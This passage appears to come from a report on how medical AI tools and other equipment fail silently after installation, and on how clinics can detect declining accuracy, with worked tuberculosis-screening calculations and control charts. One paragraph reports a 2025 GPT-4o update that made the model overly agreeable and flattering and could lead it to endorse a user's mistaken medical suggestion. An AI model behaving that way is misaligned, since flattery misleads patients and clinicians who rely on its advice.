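Finding arsenic in a well did not by itself stop people from drinking the water. Smith and colleagues doubted that testing a village's wells and painting the bad ones red in a single visit would change habits for long, because people would find the warning hard to believe when the water looked clear. New wells were expensive. *Effectiveness of Different Approaches to Arsenic Mitigation over 18 Years in Araihazar* (2019) found that over 900 deep wells and a piped system had reduced exposure for little more than 7,000 people, at $150 per person, and it favoured free testing on a massive scale. A household that knows its own well is bad can sometimes use a cleaner one nearby.

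Detecting the arsenic late was still useful. In a study that followed thousands of adults in the same district from 2000 to 2022, people whose arsenic levels fell the most had the largest drop in their risk of death, while those who kept drinking high-arsenic water had no drop. The study was observational, so people who switched wells may have differed from those who didn't in other ways.

Counts of water access in Bangladesh now include water quality, which greatly affects the result. UNICEF's *Data on the situation of children in Bangladesh* reports that in 2025, 99.0% of people used an improved source, a category that includes tube-wells, but only 37.1% had a safely managed supply after adjustment for bacteria and the WHO arsenic limit.

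### Refrigerators that freeze vaccine

A clinic's vaccine refrigerator can fail unnoticed by running too cold. Several common vaccines, including those against hepatitis B and tetanus, lose strength if they freeze. The refrigerator still runs, the vials feel cold, and a vial that froze overnight and thawed by morning may look normal at a glance. A nurse who reads the thermometer twice a day can record two safe temperatures and miss the drop between them. A child who receives a weakened dose shows no sign of it. If that child later catches the disease, the case is only weak evidence that the dose was damaged, because even an undamaged vaccine doesn't protect everyone.

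A recorder that logs the refrigerator's temperature every few minutes can show the nurse the next morning that there was a fault overnight, which she might otherwise never learn. It doesn't make the refrigerator more reliable, and the nurse still has to read the record, set aside the suspect vials and get the thermostat adjusted. The recorder works because temperature is cheap to measure and is a well-understood stand-in for vaccine strength, which a clinic cannot measure. AI tools have stand-ins too, such as the share of X-rays a tool flags as abnormal, but these are less closely linked to accuracy. A tool could flag the same share of patients every month while increasingly flagging the wrong ones.

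### Adding the time before anyone notices

For a silent fault, downtime also includes the detection delay, the time between the start of the fault and the moment someone responsible learns of it. The earlier formula then becomes:

share of time faulty = (detection delay + repair time) / (time between faults + detection delay + repair time)

The table shows hypothetical equipment that works properly for a year between faults.

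| Detection delay | Repair takes 1 day | Repair takes 7 days | Repair takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2% of time faulty | 4% | 9% |
| 30 days | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| 180 days | 33% | 34% | 37% |
| 365 days | 50% | 50% | 52% |

With a seven-day repair, increasing the detection delay from a week to 180 days raises the share of time the equipment is faulty from about 4% to about 34%. At the longer delay, cutting the repair time to one day lowers that share by only a percentage point. More reliable equipment helps more, but with two years between faults and the same 180-day delay, it would still be faulty 20% of the time. Detecting the fault within 30 days would lower the original equipment's share to 9%.

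A delay of 180 days can occur without neglect. If faults start at random times and an annual review catches every one, they will go undetected for about six months on average. If the review sometimes misses faults, the average delay will be longer.

The formula measures only time, so a tool that has become slightly less accurate counts the same as one that has become useless. It also assumes that the equipment worked at first. The contaminated tube-wells were unsafe from the start, so their faulty share is 100% until someone tests the water and the household stops drinking it. An AI tool that was never accurate on a clinic's patients would be in the same position, and monitoring it for a decline in accuracy would not reveal the fault.

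### What keeps a failure silent

These cases suggest that four conditions keep a failure unnoticed: the equipment keeps producing output, its users cannot judge the quality of that output, the harm comes late, and the harm has other plausible causes. The more of these conditions hold, the longer the failure is likely to take to detect. The last row of the table, on an AI tool that reads chest X-rays in a clinic without a radiologist, is based on how such tools work, not on measured delays.

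| Failure | Output continues | Users cannot judge it | Harm comes late | Harm has other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pump | No | No | No | No |
| Slow pump | Yes | No | No | No |
| Arsenic in a well | Yes | Yes | Yes, by years | For cancers, but much less for skin lesions |
| Frozen vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if at all | Yes |
| AI tool that misses tuberculosis | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

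An AI tool will usually run and return a score or a paragraph unless the power or the connection fails. A wrong answer normally arrives in the same format and at the same speed as a right one.

Users' ability to judge the output depends on their training. A radiologist can look at the same X-ray and disagree, but a nurse who has the tool because there is no radiologist usually cannot. Nurses can judge written advice somewhat better. They may spot a drug the clinic does not stock, but are less likely to notice that a relevant diagnosis is missing. The Nigerian study described earlier offers some direct evidence of this difficulty, since the health workers' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether care had improved.

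The other two conditions depend on the task. When software turns a nurse's dictation into notes, a nurse who reads the notes can see its errors within seconds. A scheduling tool that books two patients into one slot causes an argument in the waiting room the same week. A missed tuberculosis case or dropout risk meets both conditions, because the consequences appear late, and patients get worse and pupils leave for many reasons unrelated to software. A wrongly refused benefit claim resembles the slow pump, since the claimant knows of it at once.

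AI errors may be harder to trace than arsenic poisoning was, because they leave no distinctive sign. Hard growths on the palms and soles are so characteristic of arsenic that a dermatologist could trace a patient's illness back to the well. Smith and colleagues point out that the internal cancers arsenic causes have no special features, so the discovery would probably have taken much longer if there had been only cancers. A tuberculosis case that an AI tool missed looks like any other late diagnosis. AI tools are also harder to test than wells. A field kit can show on the spot, from one water sample, whether a well is badly contaminated, but a single X-ray with a confirmed diagnosis gives almost no information about how often a tool is wrong.

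Faults in AI are also in some ways easier to find than arsenic in the wells. A clinic that stores its X-rays can have a specialist re-read them, and the true diagnosis may emerge in months instead of decades. Arsenic levels differed so much from place to place that testers had to sample the wells one at a time, but if thousands of clinics use the same version of a model and the fault is in the model itself, one clinic that finds it can warn the others. If the fault comes from one clinic's ageing X-ray machine or its particular patients, someone still has to find it there.

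## How an AI system gets worse after installation

A fair objection to comparing AI with pumps is that a frozen model does not wear out as seals and rods do. Its accuracy falls only when the patients, machines or working habits around it change. A mechanic can fix a worn pump by fitting a new part, but installing a fresh copy of the model would not help, because the copy is identical to the original.

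An AI system's decline from such changes does not follow a schedule of age or use. Unlike a worn seal, the system can recover without repair if the world changes back.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the changes in terms of X, the information a model receives about a patient, such as age and blood results, and Y, the true outcome. The mix of patients, P(X), changes when a clinic uses a model trained on elderly people for younger ones. The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), changes in an outbreak. The chance of the outcome for a patient with given findings, P(Y | X), changes when, for instance, new guidelines attach a different diagnosis to those findings. A clinic could easily overlook this last change because its patients may look the same on record as before.

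### Changes in the patients, and in what their signs mean

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tested one unchanged formula, fitted to 2016 records, on 7.2 million veterans over five years. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores each year, no measure of performance changed significantly between 2016 and 2018. By 2020, the share of this group who were hospitalized or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and there were about 18,288 more false positives than the 2016 error rate would have produced.

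The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients, did not reveal this because it remained stable throughout. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Much of the change was in the veterans. The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, while the score still put a tenth of them in the high-risk group. That raises false positives even if the model ranks people as well as before, and it found about 48% of the true cases in both 2016 and 2020. The loss still mattered because the health service used the high-risk group to judge whether very ill patients were receiving palliative care, and fewer of the people in that group were very ill. Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the pandemic. However, the largest yearly drop was in the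 scores from December 2019, whose outcomes they measured in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached the United States, so there may be other causes too.

The signs a model uses can change in meaning after it is installed. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities gradually stopped matching what happened. Both the injury's frequency and its relationship to the signs had changed. A hospital that treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would then treat too many people or too few, even though the model still ranked them well.

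### Changes in the input

The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses a model to predict which cancer outpatients are likely to die within six months and to prompt their doctors to discuss what care the patients want. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), a study led by the oncologist Ravi Parikh, found that the model became substantially worse at identifying high-risk patients during the pandemic and did not recover over the study period. Its overall ranking of patients by risk and its calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) did not decline markedly. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the model got 7 percentage points worse at identifying high-risk patients and that a routine check uncovered the problem. Parikh told the reporter that the tool had failed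 to prompt doctors hundreds of times.

A likely reason is missing blood tests. Patients' ages, laboratory values and death rate stayed about the same, but many appointments moved to video or telephone, and the share of patients with no recent laboratory result rose from about 18% to 24%. In the later part of 2020, the model gave patients without a recent result an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others. Some of that gap is real, since doctors test sicker patients more, but the model could also rate a very ill patient who skipped a blood test as low-risk. The same error might occur at a rural clinic that runs out of test kits.

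Changes to equipment can have an even larger effect. Researchers ran a commercial AI on stored mammograms from the breast-screening service in Grampian, Scotland. In a typical month before the service upgraded the software on its X-ray machines, the AI would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women. After the upgrade, it would have recalled between 24% and 39%, although nobody had changed the AI. The first human reader's monthly recall rate stayed below 8% throughout.

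*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem with Google's mammography system. The researchers chose its cut-off score using images from 2016, then ran it in 2023 at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The model still ranked images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so only the cut-off needed correcting. In the older images, a newer model of scanner was associated with a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Week-to-week variation made drift hard to detect, even with researchers reviewing the figures.

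A new record system can also make an AI system less accurate. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) describes a widely used set of intensive-care records in which a change of software in 2008 coincided with a sudden drop in the accuracy of models that predict death.

The best-known case from clinics with few specialists is Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand, which looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports fieldwork at 11 clinics. In its first six months, the tool rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. These patients then needed a referral to a specialist. The nurses could at least see these rejections. A tool that graded every photograph, however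 poor, would have been more convenient but more dangerous, because its failures would have been harder to notice.

The Thai study also documents a change in how people used the tool. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they worried that a positive result would send them on a needless trip to a distant hospital. Measuring the model's accuracy on the photographs it receives would not reveal that fewer patients were taking part. Staff can also come to trust a tool too much, or lose skill, so that the same rate of AI errors causes more harm.

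### When the supplier changes the model

With a hosted language model, the software itself can change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises the research. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Newer models still change. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name that the supplier can switch to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

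A model's behaviour may change even when an institution asks for a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour changed between June and August under the most specific name its supplier offered. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. Suppliers can also alter the software that runs a model without changing the model itself. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in all eight runs of a test in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers attribute this to a silent update. They checked their procedure, but a fault in the test could also produce a result of exactly zero in all eight runs.

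In medicine, chatbots' answers have both improved and worsened over time, sometimes within one study. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* found that ChatGPT-4 answered 47 of 51 yes-or-no questions correctly at first and 50 of them 180 days later, but its multiple-choice performance fell below its starting level. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 cases to three chatbots between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its advice in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and some were further away.

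Performance can also improve over time. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* scored GPT-4o's treatment recommendations for cancer patients in August 2024 and again a year later. The average rose from 0.5 to 0.88, but on only four cases. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer freely available models did better on average, but models released in the same period differed so much that a recent release date did not guarantee good performance. A clinic that uses a language model for one task can lose accuracy on that task even while the models improve overall.

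Language models can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next, so a changed answer is not always evidence of an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers when researchers repeated a radiology exam several months later. That rate is much higher, but the test was different, and some of the changes may have been corrections. Performance can be steady over short periods. *AI in respiratory care* tested six models every day for a week and found no trend.

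### How common decline is

The widely cited figure that 91% of AI models get worse with time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. For each pair, they trained the model on a year of data, tested it on data from a later date, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. They repeated this with thousands of randomly chosen dates and reported "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the pairs.

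The 91% is a share of pairs in a simulation, none of which was a diagnostic tool in use. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays, eleven covered share prices, and two covered the weather in Basel. The four from health care covered how long patients waited for an examination. The paper does not state how much the error had to rise for a pair to count towards the 91%, so the figure cannot show how many models became too inaccurate to use. Vela and colleagues also kept only models that predicted well at the start and data without abrupt changes, which may have raised or lowered the figure.

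Later papers have overstated the finding. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) cites it, together with one other study, as evidence that most clinical AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years of deployment. The finding cannot support that claim because it comes from data on flights, shares, weather and waiting times.

Some models of patient waits and weather kept nearly the same error for several years. On one set of weather data, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other models, the error rose and fell in yearly cycles. A clinic therefore cannot use a model's age to predict when it will decline.

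Some medical models do decline steadily. Guan and colleagues describe four models for predicting hospital deaths, which researchers tracked across 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for over a year and then gradually lost accuracy. By contrast, the veterans' score held for two years, and in *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, a model of lung cancer deaths still gave accurate probabilities for patients from a later period without adjustment. Several of the largest changes were sudden and followed a particular event, such as a software upgrade or a change of record system. An institution can often learn the date of such an event in advance and plan a check for the week after.

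Nearly all of this evidence comes from institutions that had the records and staff to look for a decline in performance. Parikh told Scientific American that many institutions do not routinely monitor their AI products, and a decline at one of those would not appear in any study.

### What drift leaves out

People who work with AI use "drift" for nearly all of these problems, which makes it harder to choose a remedy. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring. They distinguish real changes in the world from faults in the data supply, and add that many changes in the data are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable change in it. If a new form makes nurses record temperature in Fahrenheit when the model expects Celsius, the data will change dramatically, but the remedy is to correct the form, and retraining the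 model would waste money.

The word also fits badly where a system was poor from the start. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the model used the same fixed formula everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests produced AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. These tests mainly compared one hospital with another, so the results were most likely poor because the model never suited some of the hospitals.

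Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions side by side during 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, and improved at every site. The study cannot separate the effect of the better model from that of the local tuning.

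Even the new version needed different settings at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare needed one at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases without any sign of a fault in the software. The Scottish breast-screening service would have had a similar problem from the first day of using its AI. With the supplier's preset cut-off, the AI would have recalled about 48% of women, compared with 5% under the existing service. Adjusting the cut-off to local images reduced the AI's recall rate to 13%.

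### One fault at every site

When a handpump's rod breaks in one village, the next village still has water, but clinics that use the same AI model share its faults. Suppose 1,000 clinics use an AI tool and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. In one case the faults arise separately at each clinic, and in the other they all come from the shared model.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
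|---|---|---|
| Average number of clinics with a fault each year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without any fault | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 clinics have a fault in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that someone notices a given fault within a month, if each affected clinic has a 1% chance of noticing | 1% | Over 99.99% |

Separate faults and a shared fault would affect the same number of clinics on average, but their worst years would differ. With separate faults, the number of affected clinics would almost never exceed 25, and the supplier could help them one at a time while neighbouring clinics took some of their patients. With a shared fault, a hundred-year record would probably include at most one year in which every clinic failed together.

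Shared faults also weaken second opinions. If two tools each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case only 1% of the time. Two copies of one model miss the same 10%, because they give the same image the same score. A referral hospital that runs the clinic's tool on the clinic's X-ray therefore adds no protection. Two different products trained on similar images would probably both miss somewhere between 1% and 10% of cases.

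The only advantage of a shared fault is that it is easier to detect, and that holds only if each clinic has a real chance of noticing it. If that chance were one in 100,000 a month, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 clinics would notice in a given month would be only 1%. The clinic that noticed would also have to tell the supplier, and the supplier would have to believe the clinic and warn the others.

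Shared faults have already happened with language models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted model. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o overly agreeable and flattering in OpenAI's chat application, and *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* points out that a model like this could agree with a user's mistaken medical suggestion. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, whereas a pump manufacturer could not withdraw a fault from pumps already installed. Users had complained at once because the flattery was obvious. They would probably have complained less about a model that had become slightly worse at recommending drug doses.

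A supplier's fix does not always reach every site, either. Epic released a second sepsis model, but each health care organisation had to switch to it. Wong and colleagues report figures from Epic showing that in August 2025, almost three years after the release, 95 organisations were using the second model and more than 100 were still using the original.

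## How many checked cases it takes to notice a decline

Daily users can't easily tell a tool that catches 80% of tuberculosis cases from one that catches 90%, because both catch most cases and miss some. Someone has to check enough cases against confirmed outcomes to see the difference, and a single clinic may need most of a year to see that many cases.

### Monitoring as a statistical test

Most hospitals that check their AI do so by hand and at irregular intervals. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose using hypothesis tests instead. A hypothesis test is a procedure for deciding whether a result differs from the expected one by more than chance would explain.

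The institution first needs a baseline, such as the tool's sensitivity (the share of true cases it correctly flags) when it was installed. The institution then samples recent cases, obtains the confirmed outcome for each one and recalculates the sensitivity. It must decide beforehand how far the sensitivity may fall before someone investigates.

Setting the threshold closer to the baseline detects more real declines but also causes more false alarms from ordinary bad luck. By convention, analysts often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting a decline of the size that matters. The chance of detecting such a decline is called the test's power. A one-sided test checks only for a fall in performance, not for an improvement.

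Dolin and colleagues also describe a test that only checks whether performance is above a fixed minimum the institution has set. This suits a clinic that never measured a baseline. It can also expose a tool that was poor from the start.

### A worked example from tuberculosis screening

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is among the most widely used medical AI in poor countries. It scores each X-ray, and people who score above a cut-off give sputum for a laboratory test for the bacteria's DNA. The WHO conditionally recommends such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over, and in 2025 it reported that six products met its standards (Chen, Pan and colleagues, *Beyond overall accuracy*, 2026). By December 2024, one South African programme had screened more than 450,000 people with AI-assisted X-rays through 33 mobile clinics (Gavi, *Smarter healthcare, unequal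 outcomes?*, 2026).

Suppose a clinic's software once caught 90% of tuberculosis cases, and the clinic wants to know if that has fallen to 80%. The number of true cases it has to check, n, is approximately:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity, 0.90, and p₁ is the lower one, 0.80. The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. The numerator is (0.494 + 0.337)², or 0.69, and the denominator is 0.01, so the clinic needs 69 true cases.

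Among 69 cases, the software would miss about 7 on average at the old sensitivity and 14 at the new one. The clinic could raise the alarm at 12 or more misses. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for that threshold gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the decline. Lowering the threshold to 11 misses raises those chances to 8% and 84%. The formula also assumes that the old sensitivity is known to be 90%. If the clinic has to estimate it from its own sample, it needs about 157 true cases from each period.

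Only people with tuberculosis count toward an estimate of sensitivity, but the clinic has to screen many others to find them. If 2% of the people it screens have the disease, finding 69 true cases means confirming the status of about 3,450 people. A clinic that screens 5,000 people a year would need about eight months. Fifty such clinics together screen about 1,000 people a day, so they would find 69 cases in about four working days.

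| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | People with confirmed status, if 2% have tuberculosis | Time for one clinic | Time for fifty clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 | 2.5 years | 13 working days |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 8 months | 4 working days |
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 2.4 months | 1 working day |

Smaller declines take many more checked cases to detect because the formula for the number of cases divides by the square of the decline. Detecting a five-point decline takes nearly four times as many cases as detecting a ten-point one.

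A clinic can also detect a decline sooner where the disease is more common. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on screening in and around Kampala, Uganda, where the laboratory confirmed tuberculosis in 382 of 52,835 people, or 0.7%. At that rate, the single clinic would need almost two years to detect a fall to 80%. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening confirmed the disease in 4.3% of people in a crowded district of Manila. A clinic there would need less than four months.

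Pooling saves this much time only if all fifty clinics have the same fault. If one clinic's ageing X-ray machine is the cause, the pooled sensitivity falls only from 90% to 89.8%, and that clinic has to rely on its own eight months of data. Pooling also requires someone to collect the records, perhaps as a shared service. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, expect developers to track drift and the organisations using a product to check its safety in practice. They acknowledge that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations.

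### Checking as the cases come in

A clinic probably won't wait eight months to run a single test. But if it ran a test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, and each month's sample would be too small to detect much.

Factories solved a similar problem with control charts. Staff plot a measure over time and investigate when it goes outside the limits that mark its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends these charts for medical AI and notes that the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians need to work together on an investigation.

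A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small, persistent declines well. It keeps a running total that grows when errors are more frequent than expected. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the method for surgery, and its scoring rule also works for the tuberculosis example. A missed case is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, so each miss adds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A caught case is slightly less likely at 80%, so each one subtracts about 0.12, though the total never goes below zero. It takes about six caught cases to cancel one miss, so if the software starts missing one case in five, the total tends to climb.

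If the clinic raises the alarm when the total reaches 3, a standard approximation suggests it would detect a fall to 80% after an average of about 50 true cases, or half a year. False alarms would come about once in 580 true cases, or almost six years. Fifty clinics that pooled their data would reach 580 true cases, and so have a false alarm, about every six weeks, so they would need a higher limit. With a limit of 6, they would have a false alarm less than once in two and a half years and still detect the decline in about six working days.

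*KAISEN* (2026) gives simulation results for this trade-off, using risk models for 16 diseases. With a tight limit, the charts detected 41 of 48 declines but gave false alarms in 11 of the 48 runs. With a limit twice as wide, they detected 38 and gave false alarms in three runs, but the typical delay rose from zero to two batches of data.

Small sites are at a disadvantage because they have few cases. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, found that the results of CUSUM charts depend strongly on a hospital's volume and its usual failure rate, so analysts have to allow for both. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), a CUSUM chart quickly detected a lasting drop in sensitivity, but the simulation used batches of 1,000, and the clinic in the example would need at least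 ten weeks to fill one.

A language model's advice is hard to mark right or wrong, so some developers have a second model judge it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that clinicians audit a random sample of these judgements and use a CUSUM chart to track how often they disagree with the judge. More disagreement could mean that the judge, the clinical system or the patients have changed.

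### Missed cases that never appear in the records

The calculation so far assumes that the clinic learns the true status of everyone it screens. Most programmes cannot afford this, so they usually send only people with a high score or obvious symptoms for a sputum test. When the software misses someone without symptoms, that person goes home untested and does not appear in the clinic's records as a case.

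Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 people who come to the clinic each year have tuberculosis, and that the clinic tests only the people whom the software flags. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% one year to 80% the next, the clinic finds 80 cases instead of 90. But the software flagged every case the clinic knows about, so the sensitivity calculated from the clinic's records would be 100% in both years. The drop in confirmed cases is a hint, but the number of patients with tuberculosis varies by that much from year to year by chance alone.

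The Ugandan programme shows how much the untested people matter. It asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 83% of those screened scored less, so Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of the low scorers had tuberculosis. If 0.1% of them did, the software caught 79.1% of cases at the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5. If 0.3% did, the estimated national rate, it caught only 65.6%. Changing the assumption by two people in a thousand therefore changes the estimate by 13.5 points, more than the ten-point fall the clinic hopes to detect.

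The clinic therefore has to test some of the people whom the software did not flag. If the software correctly leaves 95% of healthy people unflagged, about 4,700 people a year go unflagged, of whom 10 have tuberculosis before the decline and 20 after it. By the same formula, the clinic would have to test a random sample of nearly 3,800 of them to detect the change.

The clinic can reduce this number by testing more of the people just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more common. In Uganda, 0.8% of people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 tested positive. The clinic might test half of the people in a band like this and one in twenty of those who score lower, then count each lower scorer it tests as twenty people. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of weighted sampling. The estimate would still be rough, because one case among the lowest scorers would count as twenty missed cases.

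There are other ways to find missed cases. In *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis*, a study of district facilities in Vietnam, doctors also read every X-ray and could send a patient for testing regardless of the software's score. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* used routine records from county and township facilities in Yichang, China, to identify patients who had a confirmed diagnosis within six months of the X-ray. The first method needs doctors, and the second needs records that track patients across facilities.

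Having a specialist re-read stored X-rays is cheaper than testing sputum, but it won't reveal every missed case. Chen and colleagues describe a survey in rural South Africa in which expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 out of 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis as normal. Laboratory tests miss cases too. Among people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, a routine test on one sputum sample found only 7 of the 23 who already had the disease. A clinic that relied on that test would have counted some of the software's correct flags as false alarms.

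### What monitoring can detect without confirmed outcomes

Confirmed outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so many monitoring systems do without them. Guan and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to compare the model's recent output with its output in an earlier period. Analysts can also make the same comparison with the incoming data, such as patients' ages, or track the model's confidence scores. These checks can run every day at almost no cost.

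Simple counts work well for detecting problems with the input or the software's settings. After the Scottish breast-screening service upgraded its X-ray software, the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled, and a count was enough to reveal this.

A fall in sensitivity is much harder to see. When the software in the tuberculosis example catches 90% of cases, it flags 335 of 5,000 people, 90 with the disease and 245 without. When it catches 80%, it flags 325. The share flagged falls from 6.7% to 6.5%, which nobody would notice.

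Some declines produce no signal in measures that work without confirmed outcomes. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested four such measures on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club. The measures changed when Solozobov altered the borrowers' data, but every one stayed exactly the same when only the link between the data and the outcome changed, so that the same kind of borrower became more or less likely to repay. This was inevitable, because the model's scores depend only on the data it receives.

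These methods also give false alarms, because most changes in data are harmless. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test found a statistically significant change in the data, but none of the changes mattered in practice. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) reports the same weakness in detectors that look for changes in the input, and favours methods based on disagreement between models. Disagreement is a better sign of decline, but models that all get worse in the same way will still agree.

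### Cut-offs and software versions in real programmes

A tuberculosis programme can lose sensitivity without any change in the model if it uses the wrong cut-off. The scores are not probabilities, and their meaning differs between products. Chen and colleagues describe a South African comparison of 12 products in which a cut-off of 0.5 detected from under 50% to 89.1% of cases, depending on the product. Accuracy also depends on who is screened. Among people without active tuberculosis, one product correctly left unflagged 87.3% of those who had never had the disease but only 37.3% of those who had, because old scars resemble active disease. A programme that moves to an area with more former patients will therefore flag many more people without active tuberculosis.

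The WHO tells programmes to set the cut-off locally, and its research programme for tropical diseases has published a toolkit for doing so. Carnimeo and colleagues consider the toolkit the most rigorous approach, but warn that it requires a full research study and could be impractical for some programmes. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* found that early users had chosen their cut-offs in "diverse and unstructured" ways when they had no clear guidance.

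The Manila programme, run by Médecins Sans Frontières with the city's health department, used a simpler method. Staff ran the software on 641 X-rays that radiologists had already read and ranked the scores. The radiologists had sent 35% of those people for testing, and a cut-off of about 27 would have sent the same share. The team started at 25. It screened up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could take only 30 samples. After two weeks the software was sending too many people for testing, so the team raised the cut-off to 28, and eight months later to 32. It estimated that the second change saved 402 tests and would have missed 7 of the 340 cases found up to then. The manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 would have missed 88 of those cases, or 26%.

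This was careful work, but most people with low scores and no symptoms never had a sputum test, so the number of missed cases is unknown. The cut-off depended mainly on how many samples the laboratory could process.

*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes a pilot in rural KwaZulu-Natal in which researchers looked for missed cases. When a radiologist saw an abnormality on the chest X-ray of someone who had scored below the cut-off, a team visited that person at home to collect sputum. After comparing the scores of 1,090 people with the radiologist's readings, the researchers lowered the cut-off from 60 to 25.

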